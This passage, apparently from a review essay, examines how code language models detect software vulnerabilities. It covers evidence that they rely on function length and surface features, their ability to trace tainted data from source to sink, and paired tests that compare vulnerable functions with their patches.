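*Surface Patterns and Taint Flow in Code Language Models* first tests whether the models encode syntactic structure and size. It fits a linear regression to predict the logarithm of each metric from the embedding, the list of numbers that a network passes to its final classifier. For the number of tree nodes, R² was 0.91 for UniXcoder, 0.86 for PDBERT and 0.80 for CodeGen 2.5. A function's size can therefore be predicted well from the embedding, though the classifier does not necessarily use it.

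Next, they appended the 23 metrics to the embedding and retrained the final classifier. F1 changed by less than 0.14 points on average, which they take as a sign that metrics and models carry overlapping information. Write E for the embedding, M for the metrics and y for the label. The result suggests that

P(y | E, M) ≈ P(y | E),

meaning that the metrics add nothing to the embedding. To show that the models do not go beyond the metrics, one needs the converse, P(y | E, M) ≈ P(y | M). UniXcoder's scores do support this, because the embedding and the metrics together did about as well as the metrics alone.

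StarCoder 2 is a problem for both readings. If its F1 also barely moved from 17.09, the combined classifier did worse than the metrics alone. It must then have failed to use information in its input, so the lack of a gain is little evidence for or against overlap.

The models' predictions also correlate with the metrics, most strongly with those that are easy to read from the embedding. But a perfect detector's predictions would correlate with them too, because vulnerable functions are larger on average. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by measuring the correlation only on PrimeVul's safe functions, where a perfect detector would show none. The rank correlation between a safe function's length and the vulnerability probability it received was 0.85 for a fine-tuned CodeBERT and 0.67 for UniXcoder.

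Finally, Weissberg and colleagues looked at what happens when the metrics change. For each function they retrieved the previous and the next version from the project's history. They recorded the change in the model's prediction, Δy, and used a linear regression to estimate it from the changes in the 23 metrics. With Δs for the estimate,

R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − mean of Δy)²

is the share of the variation in Δy that the metrics account for. It was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, and close to 0 for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2.

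Weissberg and colleagues call this a causal dependence, which seems too strong. They used real commits to keep the code natural, but real commits change much more than the metrics. A programmer who adds a routine for parsing network data adds variables and loops, but also new function names, new calls and perhaps a flaw. Any of these could change the prediction, and the metrics would then correlate with the change without causing it. The researchers acknowledge that such a hidden variable would make them overestimate the influence of the metrics.

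For the two larger models, even this evidence is missing. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these models use other simple features that the 23 metrics don't cover, because models that analyzed the code in a more sophisticated way should have scored better. This is plausible but untested. The evidence for dependence on syntactic structure and size therefore comes only from three encoders with 125 million parameters each.

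### Changing only the length

In a cleaner experiment, Bian and colleagues took 133 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and their repaired versions, all of which were longer, and inserted padding into only the vulnerable versions. The padding has no effect when the program runs, so the flaw remains. They added enough to make each vulnerable version longer than its repaired version by as much as it had been shorter. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each fine-tuned encoder assigned the vulnerable version the higher probability.

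| Padding in the vulnerable version | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 28 | 22 | 19 |
| Comments from other functions | 91 | 59 | 70 | 89 |
| Comments written by a language model | 71 | 41 | 56 | 89 |
| Unused variables | 72 | 53 | 31 | 62 |
| Comments made of hyphens | 45 | 37 | 20 | 92 |

Without padding, all four encoders score far below chance, as expected if they rate longer code as more vulnerable. Padding reverses the ranking of the two versions in many pairs. When the researchers inserted the same borrowed comments into both versions, the percentages stayed between 20 and 33, so the difference in length matters, not just the presence of comments.

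The content of the padding also matters. Hyphens have no effect on GraphCodeBERT but a larger effect on CodeT5 than any other filler. Unused variables raise the count that was Weissberg and colleagues' best single metric, but they affect every encoder less than borrowed comments do, even though the comments change almost none of the 23 metrics. This suggests that the encoders respond to text length, and that the metrics track the encoders' predictions largely because longer functions contain more of what the metrics count.

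Length predicts vulnerability well enough on PrimeVul that the usual scores can hide a detector's reliance on it. Among functions with fewer than 80 tokens, 0.27% are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of those with more than 660. The longer functions are at least eight times as long, and some are far longer, so an equal risk per token could explain much of the difference. Ranking functions by length alone gives an F1 of 0.20, compared with 0.22 for CodeBERT.

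The encoders use something besides length. Bian and colleagues compared pairs of vulnerable and safe functions whose lengths differed by at most about 5%. CodeBERT gave the vulnerable function the higher probability in 67% of pairs, while length alone did no better than chance. But a simple classifier that only counts identifiers and symbols scored 65%, so most of CodeBERT's advantage over length could come from vocabulary.

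The direction of the shortcut depends on the training data. BigVul is an older collection of C and C++ functions in which size and vulnerability are less closely linked than in PrimeVul. On BigVul, CodeBERT ranked the vulnerable version higher in 60% of pairs, and it did best where the repair had added the most code. When the researchers removed vulnerable functions from BigVul's training set until size and vulnerability were linked much as they are in PrimeVul, the figure dropped to 53%.

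### Newer and larger models

One newer model depends less on length. In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and tested it on 7,270 functions from 57 projects. They report AUROC, the probability that a random vulnerable function scores higher than a random safe one, both overall and within groups of functions of similar length.

| Detector | AUROC, overall | AUROC, similar lengths |
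|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.688 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, not fine-tuned | 0.640 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on labelled functions | 0.804 | 0.767 |

The fine-tuned model's performance drops little when length stops being informative, so it must have learned other differences between vulnerable and safe functions. It doesn't seem to have learned to recognize the flaw itself, because it gave the repaired version of a function a higher vulnerability score than the flawed version in 67% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repairs usually add bounds checks and error handling, and that the model may treat these as signs of risky code. This would be a shortcut based on structure rather than length.

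For large prompted models, the evidence is indirect. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, presented separately. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a model with the encoders' shortcut should flag only the repaired version more often than only the vulnerable one. Opus 4.8 reversed the labels in 1.9% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%. GPT-5.2 did so in 1.9% and 11.1%, respectively. Only one of the 68 models, a modified Llama, had clearly more reversed pairs than correct ones.

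That is evidence against a strong length shortcut in these models, but it does not rule out a weaker one. The models gave both versions the same verdict in most of the remaining pairs, and a few added lines may be too small a change to alter a verdict that depends on a function's overall size. Cichoń and Dmitruk controlled for length when they examined the models' internal activity, but not when they examined the verdicts. A direct test would repeat Bian and colleagues' padding on a leading reasoning model. The closest result is from Zhu and colleagues, whose agent did somewhat worse after they inserted dead code, but extra code also gives an agent more to search through.

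Scores broken down by length cannot establish whether detectors depend on function size. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found that language models' F1 rises with function length in Java, C++ and C. Bian and colleagues cite another study, SecVulEval, in which models detected flaws more readily in shorter functions. If longer functions in a test set are more often vulnerable, F1 rises with length even for a detector that flags everything.

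### Feeding style to a detector on purpose

If the shape of code predicts flaws, a detector could also be given that shape as an explicit input. Biringa, Abbas and colleagues (2026) argue in *VulStyle* that programmers' habits, such as careless handling of pointers, make some flaws more likely, so a detector should take coding style into account. They first trained a 125-million-parameter model on 4.9 million functions, adding the inner nodes of the syntax trees for those in C and C++. For detection, the model receives each function with a list of its "style features".

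These features have less to do with personal style than the term suggests. The ones the researchers list are kinds of syntax-tree nodes, such as `if` statements, loops, pointer types and variable declarations. They overlap heavily with what Weissberg and colleagues count. If the list repeats a node each time it occurs, longer functions also produce longer lists.

Most of VulStyle's seemingly large reported gains shrink when examined closely. The table shows scores recalculated from the published counts of right and wrong verdicts on five test sets, alongside the flag-everything baseline.

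| Test set | F1: flag everything | F1: UniXcoder | F1: VulStyle | Recall − FPR: UniXcoder | Recall − FPR: VulStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 6.0 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 0.859 | 0.946 |
| VulDeePecker | 11.5 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Devign | 63.0 | 58.2 | 62.3 | 0.285 | 0.303 |
| ReVeal | 18.7 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 0.505 | 0.474 |
| DiverseVul | 10.9 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 0.406 | 0.364 |

Biringa and colleagues report an F1 of 97.76 for VulStyle on VulDeePecker, but that figure is the precision. The correct F1 is only 0.2 points above UniXcoder's. On Devign, VulStyle beats UniXcoder by 4 points but still scores below a baseline that flags every function as vulnerable. On ReVeal and DiverseVul, VulStyle separates vulnerable from safe functions less well than UniXcoder does, as measured by recall minus false positive rate.

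The scores also do not set a record on BigVul or Devign, as *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) lists earlier detectors with an F1 of 96.46 on BigVul and 67.86 on Devign.

That leaves BigVul as the only dataset with a clear gain, but it is poorly suited to demonstrating one because a detector could recognise most of its vulnerable functions by their formatting. According to Bian and colleagues, 59% of the functions that its security fixes changed have trailing spaces, compared with 2.3% of the other functions.

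CodeBERT's results show how much data preparation matters. It scored 83.8 in Biringa and colleagues' test but only 57.2 in the test by Bian and colleagues, who removed stray spaces, added the repaired versions as safe examples and kept functions from the same fix together when dividing the data. The VulDeePecker dataset has similar problems. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) identified artifacts in the dataset that occur in only one of the two classes, and a simple linear classifier did better on it than the neural detector of the same name.

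UniXcoder could also use the stray spaces, so the spaces alone don't explain VulStyle's 6-point lead on BigVul. Biringa and colleagues attribute the lead to combining structure with style, because F1 was 47.1 with neither, 58.6 with tree nodes alone, 61.0 with style features alone and 95.1 with both. But ordinary CodeBERT, which uses neither, reached 83.8 on the same data. The score of 47.1 therefore probably reflects a problem in how that version was trained, so the rise to 95.1 is weak evidence that the features help.

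A property of the benchmarks explains the results better than a generally useful signal does. If programmers' habits predicted flaws, one would expect at least a modest gain on DiverseVul, whose functions come from 797 projects, but there is none. A more convincing test would run all code through an automatic formatter and train and test on different projects.

Biringa and colleagues also argue that style makes their detector harder to evade, but they did not test this. They concede that the signal collapses on uniform, machine-generated code, and Help Net Security's *Can your coding style predict whether your code is vulnerable?* points out that language models now write a lot of such code. So even if programmers' habits are linked to flaws, that link might not stay useful for long.

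## Failure to follow data from source to sink

Experiments with names and padding show that irrelevant changes can change a detector's verdict. An injection flaw depends on whether untrusted data reaches the sink, and these experiments do not show whether the detector checks this. A detector that reports a flaw whenever a program contains both a source and a sink will catch nearly all injection flaws, but it will also flag every safe program that contains both.

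### A list with three items

One of the safe Java programs in the OWASP Benchmark passes the visitor's text, `param`, through a list. In shortened form:

```
list.add("safe");
list.add(param);
list.add("moresafe");
list.remove(0);
bar = list.get(1);
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE password = '" + bar + "'";
```

Java counts list positions from 0, so the program runs as follows:

| Statement | List afterwards | `bar` |
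|---|---|---|
| `list.add("safe")` | "safe" | – |
| `list.add(param)` | "safe", param | – |
| `list.add("moresafe")` | "safe", param, "moresafe" | – |
| `list.remove(0)` | param, "moresafe" | – |
| `bar = list.get(1)` | param, "moresafe" | "moresafe" |

The query contains "moresafe" whatever the visitor types. If the program read item 0 instead, or if the removal were missing, the visitor's text would end up in the query and the verdict would change.

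An analyser that treats the list as one location raises a false alarm here, as CodeQL and Semgrep did with the hash map. To avoid this, it has to track each position separately and move the taint when an item is removed. The tainted set T contains list[1] before the removal and list[0] afterwards, so reading list[1] after the removal gives a clean value.

In April 2026, Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported how language models judged this program from a single prompt, without tools. Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding and repairing security flaws. The right answer, in his view, is that nobody can exploit the code at present but that a small change could make it vulnerable. His results cover 33 models:

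| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Right in every run | o3, DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS-20b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Right in some runs | o4-mini (1 of 3), Qwen3 32B (3 of 4) |
| Partly right, borderline or unclear | Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Wrong | 20 others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, all three GPT-4.1 models and GPT-OSS-120b |

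Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that position 1 holds `param`, which is true until the fourth line removes the first item.

Fort sees something close to inverse scaling in these results, where smaller models do better than larger ones. GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, was right where GPT-OSS-120b was wrong. But the pattern is weak, since the small models GPT-4.1 Nano, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 4 31B failed and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in all three runs and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. Reasoning at length before answering seems to matter more than size. o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do this, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4.1 models do not. This is also only a tendency, because o4-mini reasons first too and was right in one run of three.

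A model can also trace the data correctly and still give the wrong verdict. GPT-OSS-120b worked through the list and still called the flaw critical. Sonnet 4.6 traced the value correctly but began its answer with a warning about SQL injection.

One program is weak evidence for any ranking, especially with one to four runs per model. Because the program is safe, a model that tends to call code safe would pass without tracing anything. GPT-OSS-20b does not have this general tendency, since it flagged a repaired FreeBSD function in all three of Fort's runs. Fort thinks that large models have almost certainly seen the program in training, which makes the successes less informative than the failures. AISLE has an interest in the result, because it argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. The test, which Fort first ran in May 2025, includes none of the leading models of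 late 2026.

### Asking about the flow itself

Deciding whether code is vulnerable involves judging both where the data goes and what deserves a warning. *Exploring Static Taint Analysis in LLMs* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested only the first. It gave ten models programs with a call to `source()` and a call to `sink()`, and asked whether data flows from one to the other. The paper's framework, LLMCapLens, assembles the programs from small handwritten blocks, such as a loop or a list operation. It then runs each program with a taint mark on every value to determine the right answer, so the labels do not depend on an analyser's approximations.

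One of the blocks is the OWASP list. In some versions the program reads the tainted item from the list, and in others it reads a constant, so a model can no longer score well by always giving the same answer. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 92.5% of the list programs and GPT-4 Turbo on 75%. GPT-4 Turbo recognised 94% of the real flows in these programs, but only 56% of the cases without a flow.

Its results on the other program features are similarly lopsided. On average, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 97.7% of flows but only 49.7% of non-flows, a false positive rate of 0.50. A plausible reason is that one unbroken chain of assignments is enough to establish a flow, but to rule one out, a model has to find a break in every possible chain. If it loses track and assumes a connection, it reports a false flow. DouBao-Pro, however, missed flows more often than it reported false ones.

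Some of these errors seem to be oversights. Zhao and colleagues read a sample of wrong answers and wrote reminders for each program feature, such as one to note how list positions change after a removal. When GPT-4 Turbo checked its answers against these reminders, it recognised 71% of non-flows, up from 50%, but 93% of flows, down from 98%.

A general instruction to trace the data helped much less than the reminders. The researchers also tested 15 vulnerable programs from a NIST collection and their 15 repaired versions. When they asked the model directly about the flaw, it flagged 29 of the 30 programs, so it classified 16 correctly. It classified 17 correctly when they told it to look for a data flow first, and 26 when they gave it the reminders.

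Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, tested tracing outside security. They took 180 functions of 21 to 100 lines, mostly solutions to programming-contest problems, in C/C++, Java and Python. Two of the researchers checked the labels by hand. The 12,553 questions concern three relations:

- *Data dependency*: a variable's value derives from another variable.
- *Control dependency*: a condition determines whether a statement runs.
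- *Information flow*: a variable influences another by either route, for instance when a program sets `y = 1` only if `x` is 0.

Data dependency is the relation closest to what taint analysis usually tracks. For each pair of variables, the models had to decide whether the relation holds and, if so, give a chain of steps connecting them. In a separate task, they had to list everything that influences a given variable. The table shows percentage results for a subset of the questions. The bottom row is calculated from the share of questions whose answer is yes.

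| Model | Data: F1 | Data: correct chains | Data: complete lists | Information flow: F1 | Information flow: correct chains | Information flow: complete lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 93.2 | 86.2 | 41.9 | 92.1 | 52.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 90.4 | 49.4 | 94.8 | 68.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.3 | 67.3 | 38.9 | 83.6 | 39.6 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 20.6 | 81.6 | 39.9 | 6.9 |
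| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 76.6 | 22.5 | 3.0 |
| Always yes | 52.3 | – | – | 73.1 | – | – |

The weaker models' high F1 scores for information flow mean little. GPT-4o beats a baseline that always answers yes by only 3.5 points, and Qwen3 235B, with 69.5, scores below it. The chains are more informative than these scores because they show that GPT-4o often recognises that one variable influences another but cannot give the route.

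The low scores for complete lists make the models look worse than they are, because a model can identify most individual variables and still rarely list them all. Suppose a model finds each influencing variable independently with probability r and never adds a wrong one. It then gets a list of n variables exactly right with probability rⁿ. For data dependency, n averages 7.7, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 49.4% implies an r of about 0.91, and GPT-4o's 12.3% implies about 0.76.

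Xie and colleagues also found that models output "yes" more often when they have to supply a chain than when they only classify. This complicates vulnerability detection, because users usually want an explanation with the verdict.

*SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,401 multiple-choice questions about C programs from the Juliet collection, in which names that reveal the label were replaced. In the questions on structure, a model judges whether changing one element of a program would affect a particular function call. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on data flow, by the number of steps between the element and the call.

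| Steps | Questions | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | CodeGemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not connected | 1,058 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 993 | 52.9 | 57.9 | 73.7 |
| 2 | 307 | 32.3 | 36.3 | 76.1 |
| 3 | 62 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 79.8 |

CodeGemma never correctly identified two elements as unconnected. Its good scores in the other rows therefore don't show that it traces data flow, since a model that treats everything as connected gets many of those questions right. The two larger models do worse with two steps than with one. They recover at three steps, but that result comes from only 62 questions and may not mean much.

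When Li and colleagues asked models whether programs were vulnerable, CodeLlama and CodeQwen flagged every program, safe or not. Llama 3.1 405B found 87% of the flaws but failed to clear 76% of the safe programs (including those where it answered "do not know"). All of these models are old, and the researchers limited each answer to 50 tokens and left out OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because of its cost. The results therefore show what models can tell without working through the code, and models can fail much more easily under that condition than under those used by Fort or by Xie and colleagues.

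The evidence on newer models is less detailed. *CoRE* (2026), an unrelated benchmark despite the name, tests whether models reason equally well about different implementations of the same Python function, and includes questions about intermediate steps. It found a pronounced robustness gap in eight leading models, along with what it calls "superficial execution". *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) found that models that wrote, translated and summarised code well were poor at producing its data-flow graph. But writing out a whole graph in a fixed format is harder than judging one flow, so that result is weak evidence of how well models handle a single source and sink.

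### Where the trace breaks

LLMCapLens varies one program feature at a time, so its results can show where models lose track of the data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models and for Tai-e, a conventional Java analyser. Always giving the same answer would score 50. Each Tai-e figure is the average of its published rates on programs with a flow and programs without one.

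| What decides whether data arrives | GPT-4 Turbo | DeepSeek-R1 | Tai-e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of statements | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Position in a list | 75.0 | 92.5 | 50.0 |
| Key in a map | 78.0 | 85.0 | 50.0 |
| Field of an object | 66.5 | 95.0 | 72.1 |
| Condition of an `if` | 83.5 | 98.3 | 81.5 |
| Case of a `switch` | 61.0 | 73.2 | 86.1 |
| Number of rounds in a `for` loop | 47.5 | 97.4 | 50.0 |
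| Number of rounds in a `while` loop | 50.0 | 69.9 | 50.0 |
| Which call a value came from | 72.0 | 85.0 | 96.3 |
| Which of several methods runs | 58.0 | 58.6 | 77.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's percentages seem to come from at most a few dozen programs per row, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. DeepSeek-R1 also received longer programs than the other models, with up to 20 blocks instead of nine.

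Models have the least trouble with overwritten values. The row on statement order covers cases such as whether a sanitizer comes before or after the sink, which is similar to moving the line `name = "guest"`. GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes there, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was right only 78% of the time.

Containers are harder, but the models beat Tai-e at lists and maps. Tai-e marks the whole container as tainted, so it raises an alarm on all of these programs. GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes are less systematic. It sometimes counted list positions from 1, and with objects it sometimes assumed that the difference between two field names was a typo and treated them as the same field. That assumption is useful when a programmer has mistyped a name, but here it makes the model report a flow that does not exist.

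To recognize that a branch never runs, a model must work out the branch's condition before it looks at the data. In one part of SV-TrustEval-C, the models had to decide whether a changed program was safe, safe but no longer functional, or vulnerable. Without worked examples, Llama 3.1 405B was right 45% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 42%, while most smaller models did about as well as guessing. The models often answered "vulnerable" even when the dangerous code was on a path that the program never takes. CORE cannot reveal this mistake, because Xie and colleagues told the models to treat every branch as possible, but it does show that conditions make tracing harder. The share of correct chains was 24 to 45 percentage points lower, depending on the model, in functions with many conditions than in functions with few.

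Loops add the difficulty that data can move up the page. In this example, `parts` comes from the visitor:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE id = "
for part in parts:
    db.execute(query)
    query = query + part
```

The first iteration of the loop sends only the constant text to the database. In the second iteration, `query` contains what the visitor typed, even though the line that put it there comes after the database call in the code. Claude 3.7's F1 in CORE dropped by 49.5 points when the influencing variable appeared later in the code than the variable it influences.

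A sanitizer that does not fit its sink poses a different kind of problem, because the data reaches the sink and the model has to judge whether it is safe there. For example, escaping text for a web page leaves `../` intact, so an attacker can still use it to reach files outside the intended directory. Taint analysis can handle this by keeping a separate tainted set Tₖ for each kind of sink k. A sanitizer for web pages then removes a value from T_page but leaves it in T_path. Neither CORE nor LLMCapLens varies whether the sanitizer fits the sink, so there is less evidence on this failure than on the others.

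*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) describes a similar mistake with a permission check. In a Python project for managing research records, the function `publish` checked the user's permission before publishing a draft. But it did not pass the draft to the check, and the default rule allowed anyone to publish, so an attacker could publish someone else's draft. The repair loads the draft first and passes it to the check. A detector that looks only for a check would classify both versions as safe.

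Models also rely on comments that describe checks. When Zhao and colleagues added false comments to their programs, such as a claim that a variable had been sanitized, the share of flows that Qwen2.5-72B recognised fell from 92% to 15%. Correct comments raised the share of non-flows it recognised from 31% to 76%. Misleading variable and function names changed either share by no more than about 7 points. The code was the same with and without comments, so much of the model's apparent tracing came from reading the comments.

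Tai-e clearly beats both models at calls across functions, as it does at `switch` statements. DeepSeek-R1 scores lowest, at 58.6%, on programs in which the flow depends on which of several methods a call reaches. Length may partly explain this, since those programs have 53 to 1,036 lines, compared with 13 to 229 for the list programs. Analysers also make errors at calls, but usually by missing a flow where a model would more likely assume one. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) reports that CodeQL passes no taint through library calls for which it has no handwritten rule.

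In real projects, the called function is often in another file. Sun and Meng tested three models on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their repaired versions, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both versions correctly. In their system, DREA, a main model forms hypotheses and a smaller one searches the project for evidence.

| Main model | Correct pairs: function only | Correct pairs: with search | Recall: function only | Recall: with search | FPR: function only | FPR: with search |
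|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 42 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26 | 34 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Access to the other files helps all three, but even the best gets fewer than half of the pairs right. More searching does not solve the problem. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the system used 37% more tokens on the flaws it missed than on the ones it found, which suggests that it often had the relevant code but failed to connect it.

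### A newer model on the OWASP programs

Most of the direct tests of tracing used models from 2025 or earlier. *ABSENTIA* (2026) provides newer evidence. It studies a system that uses language models to find access-control flaws, and it also tested that system on 677 injection programs from the Python version of the OWASP Benchmark, once with MiniMax-2.5 and once with Claude Sonnet-5.

| Flaw type | MiniMax-2.5: recall | MiniMax-2.5: FPR | Sonnet-5: recall | Sonnet-5: FPR |
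|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| XPath injection | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Path traversal | 0.98 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Command injection | 0.92 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| LDAP injection | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Code injection | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

With Sonnet-5, the system found every flaw in five of the six categories and raised no false alarm on SQL injection. Only the model differed between the two runs, so the improvement comes from the model. A model that reported every source and sink it saw could not achieve these results.

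But the system still flagged nearly half of the safe programs that query an LDAP directory, a kind of database of users and devices, and more than a quarter of those that run system commands. Sonnet-5 scored perfectly on SQL injection, so a general inability to trace data is an unlikely cause. Perhaps the safe SQL programs are easier to recognise, for instance because they use parameterized queries. MiniMax-2.5 also raised no false alarms on them, although it was much weaker elsewhere. Chance may also play a role, since Xiong and Zhang count only 32 safe LDAP programs in the Java version of the benchmark, compared with 232 for SQL.

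*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) also found high false positive rates when eight frontier models judged source code. Those rates do not distinguish false alarms caused by failing to trace the data from other false alarms.

### Are flaws with a data flow the easy ones?

Sun and Meng found that flaws that depend on data flow were easier to detect than others, although one would expect them to be the hardest if models are bad at following data. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as its main model, DREA got 69% of the pairs right for cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where untrusted text ends up in a web page, and 71% for code injection (CWE-94). None of the three models exceeded 20% for improper access control (CWE-284), which often consists of a missing permission check, or 29% for improper input validation (CWE-20).

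These percentages rest on few cases. The two good results are 9 of 13 pairs and 5 of 7, and the two poor ones are at most 2 of 7 and, apparently, 1 of 5. The difference is large enough that it probably isn't all chance, but Sun and Meng advise caution with the small groups.

The crudest form of this failure is to react only to the sink. A detector that did this would get no pairs right, because the repair usually leaves the sink in place and the detector would flag the repaired version too. DREA got some pairs right on most of the scripting flaws, which is evidence against this form of the failure.

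The models may not have traced the data. A typical repair for cross-site scripting adds a call to an escaping function. A detector could classify both the vulnerable and repaired versions correctly by flagging web output unless it finds such a call nearby, without checking which variable the call escapes. Sun and Meng similarly argue that flaws with a source and a sink offer observable cues, whereas detecting a missing protection requires reasoning about what should be there.

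The contrast between the two groups is also less sharp than it seems, since every injection flaw is a missing check too. They differ in where a reader learns that a check is necessary. A reader can tell what protection a database call with pasted-in text needs from the call alone, and a model has seen thousands of examples. Whether `publish` should check the individual draft depends on the rules of that one project. The easier category may be easier only because general knowledge is enough to recognize that a check is needed.

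Results from the security company Snyk's benchmark of JavaScript flaws fit this explanation. Language models consistently found familiar kinds of exploits, while Snyk's own analyser was better at listing every place where the same data flow recurs. Snyk sells that analyser and used its findings as the reference, so the comparison favours the analyser.

A correct verdict does not show whether a model traced the data or relied on good cues, particularly since 26 to 55% of the correct detections in Sun and Meng's tests came with an explanation that did not match the documented flaw. A better test would keep the source, the sink and the escaping call, and change only which variable the program escapes. LLMCapLens comes close to this. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 88.5% on it, which shows that a reasoning model can follow data through short programs when it has no other task. However, it scored 58.6% on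 method calls, so it is doubtful that it would follow data reliably across a project.

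## Tests that pair vulnerable code with its patch

When programmers repair a flaw, the project's history keeps two versions of the same function, one vulnerable and one safe. Both have nearly the same names, calls and layout. For example, the fix to the C function `copy_name` added only one line, `if (n >= size) return -1;`. A detector that flags this function because it is long, or because it copies text in a loop, will flag both versions and be wrong about the safe one.

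Recognising the dangerous operation is often not enough to tell the two versions apart either, because both contain it. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) marked the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions. In 113 functions, the patch left all those statements unchanged. It typically added a check further up, so the detector has to determine whether that check protects the operation below.

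Pairing controls only for cues that the two versions share. Patches mostly add code, so a model shown both versions could usually identify the vulnerable one by choosing the shorter. Paired tests therefore normally have the model classify each version separately.

### Four outcomes

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) introduced PrimeVul and a paired test. They collected 5,480 pairs, each with a vulnerable and a patched version of the same code that share at least 80% of their text. A detector can label both versions correctly, call both vulnerable, call both safe, or get both wrong by flagging only the patched one.

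A detector that ignores the code and flags each version independently with probability p labels both versions correctly with probability p(1 − p) and swaps the two labels equally often. It calls both vulnerable with probability p² and both safe with probability (1 − p)². The table gives the percentages for three such detectors and for some of the models that Ding and colleagues tested.

| Detector | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed | Right − reversed |
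|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 1.60 | 12.06 | 85.11 | 1.24 | 0.36 |
| StarCoder 2, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 8.16 | 88.30 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 6.21 | 4.79 | 83.51 | 5.50 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, two examples in the prompt | 5.14 | 71.63 | 21.45 | 1.77 | 3.37 |
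| GPT-4, reasoning first | 12.94 | 54.26 | 24.47 | 8.33 | 4.61 |

Ding and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, because it got fewer pairs right than guessing would. That comparison is unfair because random guesses about the two nearly identical versions are independent, so they are both right in a quarter of pairs and both wrong in another quarter. A detector that always gives both versions the same verdict gets no pairs right, though it is no worse than guessing at telling them apart.

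The last column is a fairer measure, and it equals recall minus the false positive rate:

recall − FPR = (right + both vulnerable) − (both vulnerable + reversed) = right − reversed

By this measure, GPT-4 did slightly better than chance. Its percentages correspond to 73 correct and 47 reversed pairs out of 564, and coin flips would produce a split this uneven only about one time in fifty. Still, the difference is under 5 percentage points, which is far too small to be useful.

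The fine-tuned models labelled most functions safe, as might be expected when only about one in 33 functions in their training data was vulnerable. Ding and colleagues tried to correct for this by penalising UniXcoder up to 40 times more for a missed flaw than for a false alarm. At the highest penalty, the share of pairs in which it labelled both versions vulnerable rose from 12% to 23%, but the share it labelled correctly went from 1.60% to 1.42%.

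A model's F1 score does not reliably show whether it can tell vulnerable code from its patch. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on six sets of pairs and compared each model's F1 with its paired results. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model called both versions vulnerable, but only 0.16 with the share in which it classified both correctly. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets, and on those five it got 8 to 12% of the pairs right.

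They also compared the two verdicts on each pair for all 68 models in their study. For 64 of them, the verdicts agreed more often than independent verdicts would, given how often the model flags code overall. These models' verdicts do depend on the function they are given, but largely on the text that the patch doesn't change.

### The same flaws, compared with different safe code

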